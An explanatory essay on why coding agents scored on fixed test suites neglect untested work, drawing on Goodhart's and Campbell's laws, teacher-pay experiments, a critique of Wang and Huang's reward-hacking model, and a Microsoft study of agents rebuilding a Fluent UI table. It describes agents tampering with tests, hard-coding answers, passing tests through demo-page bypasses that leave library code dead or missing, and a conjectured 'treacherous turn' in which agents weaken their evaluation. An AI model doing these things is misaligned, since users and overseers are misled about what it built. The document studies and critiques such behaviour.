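# How agents scored on a fixed test suite come to neglect what the tests do not check

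## What does a fixed test suite measure, and what does it leave out?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software with little human help. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides it into a language model, which takes in and produces text, and a harness, the ordinary code around the model. The model outputs a request to open a file, edit a line or run a command. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a response that contains no request.

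People judge a finished program mostly by a test suite, a fixed set of automatic checks, each of which the program passes or fails. The pass rate is the share of tests that the program passes. When the pass rate is the measure of success, it is called the score. Gui describes the usual training set-up, in which the builders take an old version of a public software project, a description of a fault that its developers later repaired, and a set of tests that fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. The model earns its reward when its own repair passes the tests. Tests also matter after training. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that agents are starting to produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the main thing people look at.

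An agent working towards a high score on a fixed test suite may put its effort into what the tests check and neglect the rest of the job. Even for a very small program, the rest can include a lot.

### Five tests for a sorting function

Suppose a company asks an agent for a function that sorts lists of whole numbers and that other teams can install and maintain. The specification describes what the software must do, either in prose or as a reference program whose behaviour the new one must match. For sorting, the specification is that the function must take any list and return the same numbers, including repeats, from smallest to largest. The test suite runs the function on [3, 1, 2], the empty list, [5], [2, 2, 1] and [9, −4, 0], and compares each result with the right answer.

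Very different programs pass all five tests. Merge sort and bubble sort both pass, and both sort every list correctly. For a million numbers, though, bubble sort may need about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort, a standard fast method, needs about 20 million. Because none of the test lists has more than three entries, a program can also pass by comparing the first number with the second, the second with the third, and the first with the second again, swapping any pair that is out of order, and then stopping. That program fails on [4, 3, 2, 1]. A lookup table that stores the five test lists with their answers and returns any other list unchanged also passes.

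So the five checks leave out nearly all inputs, the code's speed, whether a colleague could read it, and whether another team could install it. Some of these omissions are easy to fix with similar tests (more inputs, a time limit, a trial installation). Readability is harder to test because no input-output pair can measure it.

Adding inputs does not always fix a test suite, either. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, treat a test as an input paired with an oracle, the rule for judging the output. A suite can have too few inputs or too weak an oracle. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes a real sorting case in which the oracle was at fault. MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving their code to pass more tests, on a sorting program with a bug. The tests checked whether the numbers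 in the output were in order, and they counted an empty list as ordered. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time. More inputs would not have exposed the fault, but checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have.

### Why every practical suite is a sample

There are 10²⁰ lists of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99. A machine that tried a billion of them per second would need more than three thousand years to cover lists of this one length. Exhaustive testing is rarely practical unless a function has only a handful of possible inputs. A proof can cover every input, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely enough to prove.

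Sion and April put the consequence in terms of sets. Let S be the specification and T the test suite. If the tests are correct, then

{programs that satisfy S} ⊆ {programs that pass T},

and the set on the right is far larger, because T covers a small part of the input space. A perfect score places a program in the larger set. It does not say whether the program also belongs to the smaller one.

Like an opinion poll, a test suite can be informative even though it is only a sample. If a programmer writes a sorting program without seeing the five test lists, and it passes all five, that is fair evidence that the program can sort. The evidence weakens when the programmer can see which tests fail and keep changing the code until they all pass. By then the program has been fitted to those five lists, and the pass rate no longer estimates how it would do on others.

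Hence the distinction between visible and held-out tests. Visible tests are those whose results the agent can obtain while it works, even if it cannot read their code; a list of test names marked "pass" or "fail" is already something to work towards. Held-out tests check the same specification, but the agent never sees or runs them. The test gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, in percentage points. Take [4, 3, 2, 1], [6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1], [8, 3, 8, 1, 5], [1, 2, 3] and [7, −7] as held-out lists for the sorting function:

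| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 points |
| Bubble sort | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 points |
| Three comparisons, then stop | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60 points |
| Lookup table | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80 points |

The test gap reveals the two programs that cannot really sort. It does not show that bubble sort is slow, and it would be zero for a merge sort that nobody could read or install. It measures only shortfalls in the behaviour that the held-out tests exercise. Zhao and colleagues caution that the held-out tests in their own benchmark are also a finite suite, so a small gap does not prove a program correct.

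The measure also depends on both suites testing only what the specification requires. One of Zhao and colleagues' tasks is to build a database. The visible tests check each kind of query operation separately, while the held-out tests combine several in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, so an agent that followed it should pass both suites. If the held-out tests checked something the specification never mentioned, a gap between the scores would only show that the agent had failed to guess the requirement.

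### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The general worry is much older than coding agents. It is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to the law appears in a paper that Goodhart, then an adviser to the Bank of England, gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..."

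Goodhart was referring to a relation between the quantity of money in the British economy and people's incomes, which economists thought was stable. Some wanted the government to steer incomes by setting a target for money. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the relation had already broken down in the early 1970s, which made him unwilling to support rigid targets. The Thatcher government still adopted one after 1979, against the Bank of England's warnings. When the Bank removed a control on deposits in 1980, the target measure rose by nearly 5% in a single month, more than twice what the Bank had forecast, and no similar surge in incomes followed.

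The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a related law at about the same time, and arguably earlier. He held that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. In another, private contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on how much their pupils' test results improved, taught the children the answers to questions from the final test.

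The version that most people quote came later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that she was writing about examination performance.

These sayings are often treated as one law, but they differ in whether they cover the work that nobody measures. Goodhart's remark is about a statistical relation that breaks, and Strathern's is about a measure that loses its value. Only Campbell's, at least in its second half, covers what happens to unmeasured work. The employment office is probably the closest precedent for the coding agent that neglects untested work. The placements there were real, and the harm was to people whom the count did not single out. Economists have since modelled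 this pattern as a problem of divided effort.

### The core deliverable and the craft around it

Some kinds of neglect do more harm than others. The core deliverable is what must be present for the request to be met. For the sorting request, it is a function that sorts any list. Peripheral craft is everything else that makes the work good, such as clear variable names or tests the author writes for whoever changes the code next. Leaving out such tests does no harm on the day of delivery, but it does later, when a change breaks the function and nobody notices.

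The phrase "peripheral craft" comes from *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026). The researchers asked agents to rebuild a table component for web pages as a reusable library, which is code that other programs can call. The library was the core deliverable. To assess craft, they looked at the agents' own tests, strict typing (a compiler setting that rejects code with vague or mismatched kinds of data), and the package manifest, a file that publishing and installation tools need.

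Which requirements are core and which are peripheral depends on the request. The imaginary company asked for a sorting function that other teams could install, so the installation files are part of the core. If it had wanted a few lines for a single script, they would be a nicety. Similarly, speed is peripheral for lists of ten numbers but becomes essential for lists of a hundred million. Ma and colleagues' classification can be questioned for the same reason, since anyone who ordered a reusable library to publish would hardly call the missing manifest peripheral. Any claim that an agent lost "only" craft therefore has to be checked against what the user asked for.

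A missing core deliverable can be hard to notice. Suppose the tests check the sorting library through a demonstration page that should call the library whenever it needs a sorted list. If the agent writes a separate sorting routine directly into the page, every test passes even if the library is unused or does not exist. This is a bypass, a way to pass the tests without using the core deliverable. Ma and colleagues check for it with a no-op ablation, in which they replace a piece of the library with code that does nothing and rerun the tests. Whether the pass rate falls shows whether the tests depended on that piece.

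### Narrowing and what resembles it

Narrowing is a shift of effort towards what the score counts and away from what it does not, so one finished program is not enough to establish it. If the program has no manifest, the agent may have narrowed, or it may never write manifests. Telling these apart requires a comparison, ideally of the same agent on the same request with and without the tests.

Tampering with the tests is different from narrowing. Gui lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways to collect a reward without doing the task, along with writing programs that exit early and report success. Sion and April cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which agents frequently changed or circumvented tests that contradicted the specification. Running an untouched copy of the suite usually distinguishes the two problems, because a program that owed its score to altered tests fails,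 while one that suffers only from narrowing still passes. The lookup table is harder to classify because it leaves the tests alone but abandons everything except the scored inputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists such code as "visible-test overfitting" and identifies it by branches that depend on sample inputs, file paths or expected strings. The lookup table is perhaps best regarded as an extreme form of narrowing, in which even the core deliverable is missing.

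A high score can also come from memory. Many training tasks and benchmarks draw on public projects, so a model may have seen the real repair before. Gui counts such recall as honest work because the knowledge was in the model when the run began. Others may disagree, but recall does not imply neglect. A repair remembered from the original developers may well be complete and readable, and would probably pass held-out tests too. However, recall undermines the score as evidence of ability. Ma and colleagues guarded against this by having the agents move the table component to a different programming framework, for which their training data held no matching library.

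A gap can also come from inability. An agent whose database fails on combined queries may have ignored them because no visible test covered them, or it may be unable to make them work. Adding the missing tests is one way to find out. When Zhao and colleagues did so, the gap shrank sharply on one task, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had no signal that it was needed. On several others the gap barely moved, and on one it grew, apparently because the work was hard. Only the first result fits narrowing. The question is usually easier to settle for craft, since an agent that writes a manifest when it has no tests to run, but omits it when it does, clearly knows how to write one.

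"Reward hacking" means raising the score without achieving the goal it stands for. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes solutions that satisfy the letter of a task but do not solve it as desired, which leaves open whether intent matters. Zhao and colleagues count any positive test gap as reward hacking, though they acknowledge that the most common failures they saw were not deliberate. Their definition seems too broad, because an ordinary bug also produces a gap. Ma and colleagues distinguish their finding from reward hacking, since their tests were sound and a correct library would have passed them all. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, the sorting program that stops after three comparisons is a reward hack even if the error was accidental, but a merge sort without the installation files the company asked for is not.

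## Why would an agent neglect work that no test checks?

The economic theory of divided effort grew out of a puzzle about wages. Many jobs pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist, though employers should use pay for results widely if it makes people work harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explained this by looking at jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In such jobs, pay for results affects where people put their effort as well as how hard they work.

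Their opening example was a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills the exams tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing.

### Rewarding one task out of two

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. Effort costs the worker something and benefits the employer, who sees only signals of it. These signals may be noisy, and some tasks may have none. The employer sets a rate of pay for each signal, and the worker then chooses the effort levels that maximize pay minus the cost of effort.

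The outcome depends on how work on one task affects the worker's cost of doing another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost (the cost of a little more effort) of the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. Tasks that compete for the same hour are substitutes. If preparing one lesson makes the next one easier to prepare, the two are complements.

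Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, and the worker does some of task 2 without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay on task 1 then reduces to

v₁ − v₂ × (c₁₂ / c₂₂).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, c₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and c₂₂ is how much effort on task 2 raises its own marginal cost. If task 1 were the whole job, the employer should pay v₁ for it. When the tasks are substitutes, c₁₂ is positive and the best rate is lower, because paying for task 1 draws effort away from task 2. If the tasks are equally valuable and compete one for one (c₁₂ = c₂₂), the best rate is zero. When the tasks are complements, c₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more than v₁, because paying for task 1 also increases effort on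 task 2.

In a second, more extreme example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. The contractor is content to work, say, 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and does not mind how that time is divided, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds a small bonus for speed, the contractor can earn more without working more by shifting time from care to speed, so he shifts all of it. Even a tiny bonus therefore makes the job worthless, and a fixed wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

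The result is this extreme only because the contractor has no preference between care and speed. A contractor who took even a little pride in the work would not give up all care for a tiny bonus.

Only the structure of the argument carries over to a coding agent, which earns no wage and does not tire. Its effort is limited because it can process only so much text and use only so much computing time on one job, so whatever it uses on a failing test is not available for documentation. The counterpart of pay is whatever makes the agent favour a high score, such as training that rewarded passed tests or an instruction to make every test pass.

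### A measure with the wrong proportions

Effort can also be misdirected when the measure responds to everything the worker does. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that reward something other than the employer's own objective. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best effort, even from a worker who does not mind risk, and their performance depends on how the measure is related to the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the workers in Baker's model as misallocating their effort across contingencies. The five sorting tests are a measure of this kind, since an agent that knows the five situations they cover can put its effort there.

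Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, use a simple model of this kind. A teacher spends t₁ hours on good teaching and t₂ hours on drilling for the exam. Leaving out chance,

learning = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ and score = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂.

A bonus on scores can reduce learning when good teaching does more for learning (f₁ is larger than f₂) but drilling does more for the score (g₂ is larger than g₁). Say an hour of good teaching adds 3 units of learning and 1 point to the score, while an hour of drilling adds 1 unit of learning and 2 points. A teacher who would give three hours of good teaching without a bonus produces 9 units of learning. If the bonus turns this into four hours of drilling, learning drops to 4. But if it gets four hours of drilling from a teacher who would otherwise give only one hour of good teaching, learning rises from 3 units to 4. So rewarding a badly distorted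 measure can still help where people were doing little to begin with.

### Two experiments on teachers' pay

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) analysed a randomised trial in 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 of the schools, chosen at random, in 1998 and again the next year. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical monthly salary. They went to teachers at the schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, on government exams. The formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed the exam, so that teachers would not benefit from weak pupils dropping out.

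By the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. About two-thirds of the gain came from more pupils sitting the exam, and the rest came from higher marks. Entering more pupils was an easy way to raise the formula score, because even a pupil who guessed could expect to beat the score given for absence. The dropout rate did not change, so the extra candidates were children who were already enrolled. On a separate exam that the charity set and that did not count towards the prizes, the second-year difference was close to zero. Teachers in the prize schools missed school about as often as those in the comparison schools and set no more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. After the prizes ended, the advantage on the formula disappeared.

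This is good evidence that the extra effort was narrow, but weaker evidence of neglect, because attendance and homework stayed level instead of falling. Glewwe and colleagues note that they saw no harm to broader outcomes, which might have appeared if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes. Their estimates are also imprecise, and the gain on the rewarded exam did not differ significantly from the gain on the unrewarded one.

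Muralidharan and Sundararaman's own experiment, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, had a better result. It covered 300 government primary schools. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus if their own pupils improved. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's improvement, and the last 100 had no bonus. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point by which average maths and language scores improved, beyond a threshold of 5% in the first year. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

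After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although teachers earned no bonuses for those subjects. The gains also appeared on questions that had not been in earlier tests, and on questions that tested familiar ideas in an unfamiliar form.

The most likely explanation for the unrewarded gains in science and social studies is spillover from maths and language. A child who reads better, for example, also learns more from a science book. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman accounted for how much each pupil had improved in maths and language, the bonus schools had almost no further advantage in the other two subjects, so the gains do not seem to have come from extra work on them. As in Kenya, teachers did not come to school more often. In interviews, though,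 64% of teachers in bonus schools said they had done special preparation for the tests, against 32% elsewhere, and they reported more practice tests and more classes after hours.

It is unclear why the two programmes turned out differently. Muralidharan and Sundararaman note that on any given day a quarter of Indian teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching, which left a lot of room for extra effort. They also suggest that exam practice in India may not differ much from ordinary good teaching. Room for extra effort cannot be the whole explanation, since Kenyan teachers were absent about a fifth of the time. Prizes for whole schools may have been too weak an incentive in Kenya. In India, school-wide bonuses raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for individual bonuses, but that was still a clear gain. Glewwe and colleagues add that teacher training and the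 method of measurement could matter.

However, science is closely related to maths. Both studies also looked mainly at exam results and visible classroom behaviour, not at the curiosity and creative thinking that critics of such pay worry about. The Indian result suggests that rewarding some work can improve related work, but it gives less reason to expect improvement in work that has little in common with what is scored.

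### Wang and Huang's model of an AI agent

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI and reach a much stronger conclusion. They argue that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover, and they call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

Their main result rests on four axioms: the quality of the work has more than one dimension, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality does, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its effort is finite. The model then works as follows. There are N qualities, each of which improves with the effort the agent puts into it, though with diminishing returns. The efforts e₁, e₂ and so on must fit within a fixed budget. The user attaches a true weight wᵢ to quality i. The evaluation covers only K of the N qualities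 and attaches a reward weight rᵢ to each of those. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these effective weights:

- for a tested quality, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an untested quality, (1 − λ)wᵢ

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how far the evaluation, rather than what the user really values, drives the agent's behaviour. Near 0 the agent works almost entirely for the user's aims, and near 1 almost entirely for the score. Wang and Huang assume only that the agent's behaviour fits the formula, not that the agent carries out the calculation. They propose estimating λ by comparing what an agent does with and without the evaluation.

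Proposition 1 compares the agent's allocation of effort with the one that would be best for the user. According to the proposition, the agent never puts too much effort into untested qualities, and it puts in too little if every quality gets some effort under both allocations. The total value of the work is also lower under the agent's allocation.

The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight. For an untested quality the ratio is 1 − λ. For a tested one it is 1 − λ plus λrᵢ/wᵢ, which is always larger. The agent divides its effort so that a little more would bring the same weighted return on every quality. If an untested quality received more effort than under the best allocation, all the others would have to as well, because none has a lower ratio. The total would then exceed the budget, so no untested quality can receive more effort than under the best allocation.

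Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index and propose calculating it before releasing an agent. A developer can obtain the reward weights of a reward model, a neural network trained to score outputs, by differentiating the network. Wang and Huang use the index to explain why chatbots flatter their users or write too much. In their account, the reward model gives more weight to pleasing or lengthy answers than users would.

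### Two qualities, one of them tested

Suppose a user values correct output and readable code equally, each with a true weight of 1. Only correct output is tested, with a reward weight of 1, and the effort budget is 1. The effective weight of correct output is then 1 for any λ, and that of readable code is 1 − λ. The best allocation for the user is half the effort on each.

Suppose first that each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent balances its effort when

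1 / (2√e₁) = (1 − λ) / (2√e₂),

so that e₂/e₁ = (1 − λ)². For λ = 0.5 the ratio is one quarter, which means 0.8 of the effort goes to correct output and 0.2 to readable code. The total value is √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.34. An even split would have given 1.41, so the loss is about 5%.

Other kinds of returns lead to a different pattern. If each quality equals ln(1 + e), where ln is the natural logarithm, the effort on readable code is (1 − 2λ)/(2 − λ), which reaches zero at λ = 0.5.

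| λ | Square root: effort on untested quality | Square root: value lost | Logarithm: effort on untested quality | Logarithm: value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 1% | 0.29 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 5% | 0 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 23% | 0 | 15% |

With square roots, the first bit of effort on a quality brings an extremely high return, so the agent always puts some effort into every quality. With logarithms, the first bit brings only an ordinary return. Once the agent cares only half as much about readable code as about correct output, it does better to spend its whole budget on correct output and none on readability. So whether the agent neglects a quality partly or completely depends on both λ and how much a small first effort would achieve.

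The example also shows that one of Wang and Huang's corollaries is wrong. They claim that a tested quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. But if the reward weight of correct output drops from 1 to 0.9, with square-root returns and λ = 0.5, correct output still gets 0.78 of the effort, far above the ideal 0.5, because readable code has lost even more weight. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others, not on whether the index is above or below 1.

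### How inevitable is it?

Proposition 1 holds whenever every quality gets some effort under both allocations. Wang and Huang also state it for cases where some qualities get none, but in those cases the loss can be zero. In the example with logarithmic returns, if the user values correct output three times as much as readable code, the best allocation already puts the whole budget into correct output. The agent does the same, so nothing is lost. Even where a loss is certain, it can be tiny. With equal true weights, square-root returns and λ = 0.1, the agent loses about 0.1% of the value. The proposition does not specify λ, and Wang and Huang do not measure it for any real agent.

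A more serious problem is how the model represents evaluation. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than the quality of the work, but the formula for the effective weights also assumes that the evaluation measures some qualities and omits the rest. Suppose the score in the example were the sum of correctness and readability. It would have one dimension where the work has two, so it would satisfy the axiom. Yet an agent that maximised it would split its effort evenly, as the user wants, whatever the value of λ. The distortion comes from reward weights that are out of proportion to true value, and combining many qualities into one number does not necessarily cause that.

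Wang and Huang anticipate a version of this objection, in which one evaluator judges the agent's whole course of work. They reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, so the agent can improve in only one direction, and everything at right angles to it is uncontrolled. But if true value rises fastest in that direction, the agent needs no other. Their reply does identify a real problem, since a single number gives an agent little information about what to fix and learning from it may be slow, but that is different from learning the wrong priorities.

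Nobody has a score that equals true value. An evaluator would have to recognise readability and packaging to weigh them properly against correct output. But even a rough attempt can help a lot. If the score in the example gave readable code half its proper weight instead of none, the loss would fall from 5% to 1% at λ = 0.5, and from 23% to 4% at λ = 0.9. A practical evaluation will almost certainly cause some distortion, but its designer can partly control how much.

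The model also assumes that each quality has its own separate effort. Wang and Huang accept that effort on tested qualities may benefit untested ones, as careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. An imperfect overlap can remove the loss entirely, though they hold that it can only reduce it. In the square-root example, if a quarter of the effort on correct output also counts towards readable code, perhaps because an agent that tidies its code finds bugs more easily, the loss is about 2%, even at λ = 0.9. If half the effort counts, there is no loss, because the best allocation for the user already puts the whole budget into correct output. The Indian schools are probably a case of this sort. In software, readable structure seems more likely to benefit from shared effort than a package manifest, which does nothing to help a sorting function pass its tests.

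### More tools, less coverage

The second proposition concerns agents that use many tools, such as a web browser, a database and a program that runs code. Wang and Huang add a fifth axiom for it. Each tool brings at least one new quality (does the agent use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact (is the output of one suitable as input for the other?). If α is the share of pairs that interact, T tools bring at least

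T + α × T(T − 1)/2

qualities. For α = 0.5, that is 32.5 qualities with 10 tools and 2,575 with 100. Suppose the developers can afford three checks per tool, each covering one quality. They then cover at most 92% of the qualities with 10 tools, but no more than 12% with 100. The proposition states that coverage falls towards zero as tools multiply, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang expect this to be the normal case, because connecting one more tool costs about the same each time, while testing it against all the existing ones costs more and more.

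The arithmetic is right, but it depends on α staying the same as the number of tools grows. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, 100 tools have no more than 600 qualities, and three checks per tool could cover half of them however many tools there are. The argument also assumes that each quality covered takes some minimum effort, although one test of a complete task can exercise many interactions at once. It also counts all qualities equally, though most pairs of tools may hardly matter to the user.

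Wang and Huang then conclude that the distortion itself must grow as coverage falls. They cite Proposition 1 for this, but it does not contain that claim, and in some cases the distortion shrinks instead. The table below uses an example with many equally valued qualities, square-root returns and λ = 0.5. In the middle column, each tested quality has a reward weight of 1. In the right-hand column, the reward weights always add up to the total true value of all the qualities, so they become more concentrated as fewer qualities are tested.

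| Share of qualities tested | Value lost, reward weight fixed at 1 | Value lost, total reward fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 80.3% |

If each tested quality has a fixed weight in the reward, it gets four times the effort of an untested one. But if only one quality in a hundred is tested, the tested qualities together take about 4% of the agent's effort, and the agent spreads nearly all the rest as the user would want. If the total reward is instead fixed and divided among fewer and fewer tested qualities, those qualities come to take most of the effort. A pass rate is arguably closer to this second case, since it runs from 0 to 100% however little the suite covers. Wang and Huang's conclusion may well hold for agents scored on tests, but only with the added assumption that the total reward stays the same as fewer qualities are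 tested.

They also propose giving the same model more and more tools to see whether the qualities that nobody evaluates get worse, but they leave this experiment to future work. Zhao and colleagues found that the test gap grows with program size, which is consistent with falling coverage, though program size is not the same as the number of tools.

### Agents that weaken the evaluation

So far the evaluation has been fixed, and the agent has only shifted its effort. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate. (The labels fit the two laws loosely, since Campbell's own examples include plain neglect of whatever nobody counted.)

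Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent does best to put all its resources into the work until its capability passes a threshold. After that, further work brings so little extra return that the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture that, just above the threshold, a more capable agent may leave the user worse off. They present this as an economic mechanism for the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system cooperating while it is weak and defecting once it is strong. In their version, the agent's aims stay the same and only its resources grow.

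The paper acknowledges that it proves neither conjecture, but the gap looks larger than the paper suggests. In the model as it stands, an agent has no reason to make a quality harder to evaluate, because it would just lose the reward for that quality. It could gain if the lost reward moved to the qualities still being evaluated, as in the right-hand column of the table. Without an assumption like that, the model has no threshold to cross.

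A milder part of the argument would apply even if the agent gained nothing. Wang and Huang suggest that more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, so a fixed evaluation captures less of it. This seems plausible for a fixed test suite. Five sorting tests cover a smaller part of a large data-processing library than of a ten-line function, even if nobody tries to hide anything.

### Cheap work and unspent budgets

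Scarce effort explains some kinds of neglect better than others. Making a large program readable may take hours, and an agent with a limited budget could reasonably spend that time passing more tests. A package manifest takes only a few lines, and the first minute of work on it brings almost all the benefit. The model predicts that an agent will do at least a little work in such cases. If an agent leaves the manifest out, either λ is very close to 1 or the cause is something other than scarcity.

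The agent may neglect untested work because it stops early. Wang and Huang's agent always uses up its budget, because more effort always improves something that carries weight. A real test score has a maximum, so once every test passes, further work on the tested behaviour cannot raise it. An agent that gives any weight to the rest of the job should then use its remaining budget on that. If it instead takes the last passed test as a sign that the job is finished, the manifest will be missing however large the budget was.

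## What changes when an agent can run the tests while it builds?

To find out whether an agent neglects the rest of a job once every test passes, researchers can give it the same job with and without tests it can run, allow plenty of time, and read the code as well as the score. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft did this in June 2026. No run hit a limit on time or on the amount of text processed, and each ended when the agent declared the job finished.

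### Rebuilding a table component

The agents had to rebuild the table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components, in Angular, a framework for building web pages. Office 365 and Teams use Fluent UI. People can sort the table, select its rows, resize its columns and move around it with the keyboard. The original has about 5,800 lines of code written for React, a different framework. Its behaviour served as the specification, so even its bugs counted as correct.

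The request was for a library, whose public parts other applications import by name, as Angular's *Creating libraries* explains. The task description specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos". It also listed the features to rebuild and the form each should take. Selection, for instance, was to be a service, which in Angular is an object that components can share. This one would keep track of which rows are selected.

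Ma and colleagues used GitHub Copilot CLI, a commercial command-line agent, with two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Copilot has separate default instructions and tools for each model, so they treat the two combinations as separate products and call them Claude and GPT. Each did the job three times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 18 runs. The agents started in a folder with no project code and had free access to the internet.

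The score came from 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser through Playwright, a program that clicks and types as a user would. Each test checks one visible behaviour, and the React original passes them all. Agents with access could run the suite as often as they liked, but they saw only each test's name and whether it had passed, not its code. Some names are detailed. For example, "cell height is 34px (smaller than medium 44px)" contains the expected value. But no name indicates where in the code a behaviour should go.

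### Three sets of instructions

The task description was the same in every run, and it mentioned that automated checks would cover part of the required behaviour. So even the agents without access had notice that someone would test their work. Only a second file, with working instructions, varied:

- **No access.** The agent had to build and test its components, make sure they behaved like the React original, and exit when it believed the work was complete and correct.
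- **Access with a warning.** The file added the test tool and a read-only copy of the React table's demonstration pages. It presented the tool as an optional helper, with the advice "Use it as a development aid, not as the goal."
- **Access without the warning.** The agent had to verify its work with the tool, read the names of any failing tests, fix the components and run the tool again. It could exit when the tests passed "and you've covered what the task requires".

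The same 222 tests were therefore held-out tests in the runs without access and visible tests in the others.

The looser of the two versions with test access dropped the warning and also a sentence advising the agent to use services or similar constructs for state, meaning whatever the table has to remember. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several things at once and base no claim on comparing the two versions. They stress that the looser version never told the agent to treat passing as the goal. That is true of the wording, but passing was one of two stated conditions for stopping, and the only one the agent could check with a single command.

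Such instructions are fairly normal. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent, advises users to give the agent a check it can run, so that it keeps working until the check passes.

### Why the tests run on a demonstration page

A library of table components displays nothing by itself, and a browser test needs a page that uses the components. The 222 tests therefore run on a demonstration application, which an agent had to build before it could use them. The React table's demonstration pages use Storybook, a common tool for showing components outside the application they belong to. Developers save each variation of a component as a "story", such as a table with sortable columns or one with checkboxes, and a story can double as a test case. Ma and colleagues' tests look up each story by an identifier and work with any demo that provides the right identifiers.

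This makes a bypass possible. In the example of the imaginary sorting library, the code that reorders the rows after a click on a column header can be in the library or in the demonstration page, and the tests pass either way.

### The audit and the ablation

Ma and colleagues therefore inspected four subsystems of the table that have to remember something: selection, sorting, column resizing and grid navigation (moving between cells with the keyboard). For each one they located the library's code and the demo's code, and counted the places where the demo calls the library. There are three verdicts:

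- **In use** (ND in the paper, for "no disposition detected"): the demo calls the library and does not have its own version.
- **Dead** (L2): the library has code for the subsystem, but the demo has its own version and never calls the library's.
- **Missing** (L1): the library has no code that keeps track of the state, so the behaviour exists only in the demo.

The researchers then checked the verdicts with the no-op ablation. Column resizing, for example, has 29 tests. In one GPT run that had passed them all, the audit classed the library's resizing code as dead. When they emptied the methods that set a column's width, all 29 tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did call the library, the same edit made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The other 17 presumably check things that do not depend on the width changing, such as whether the resize handle appears.

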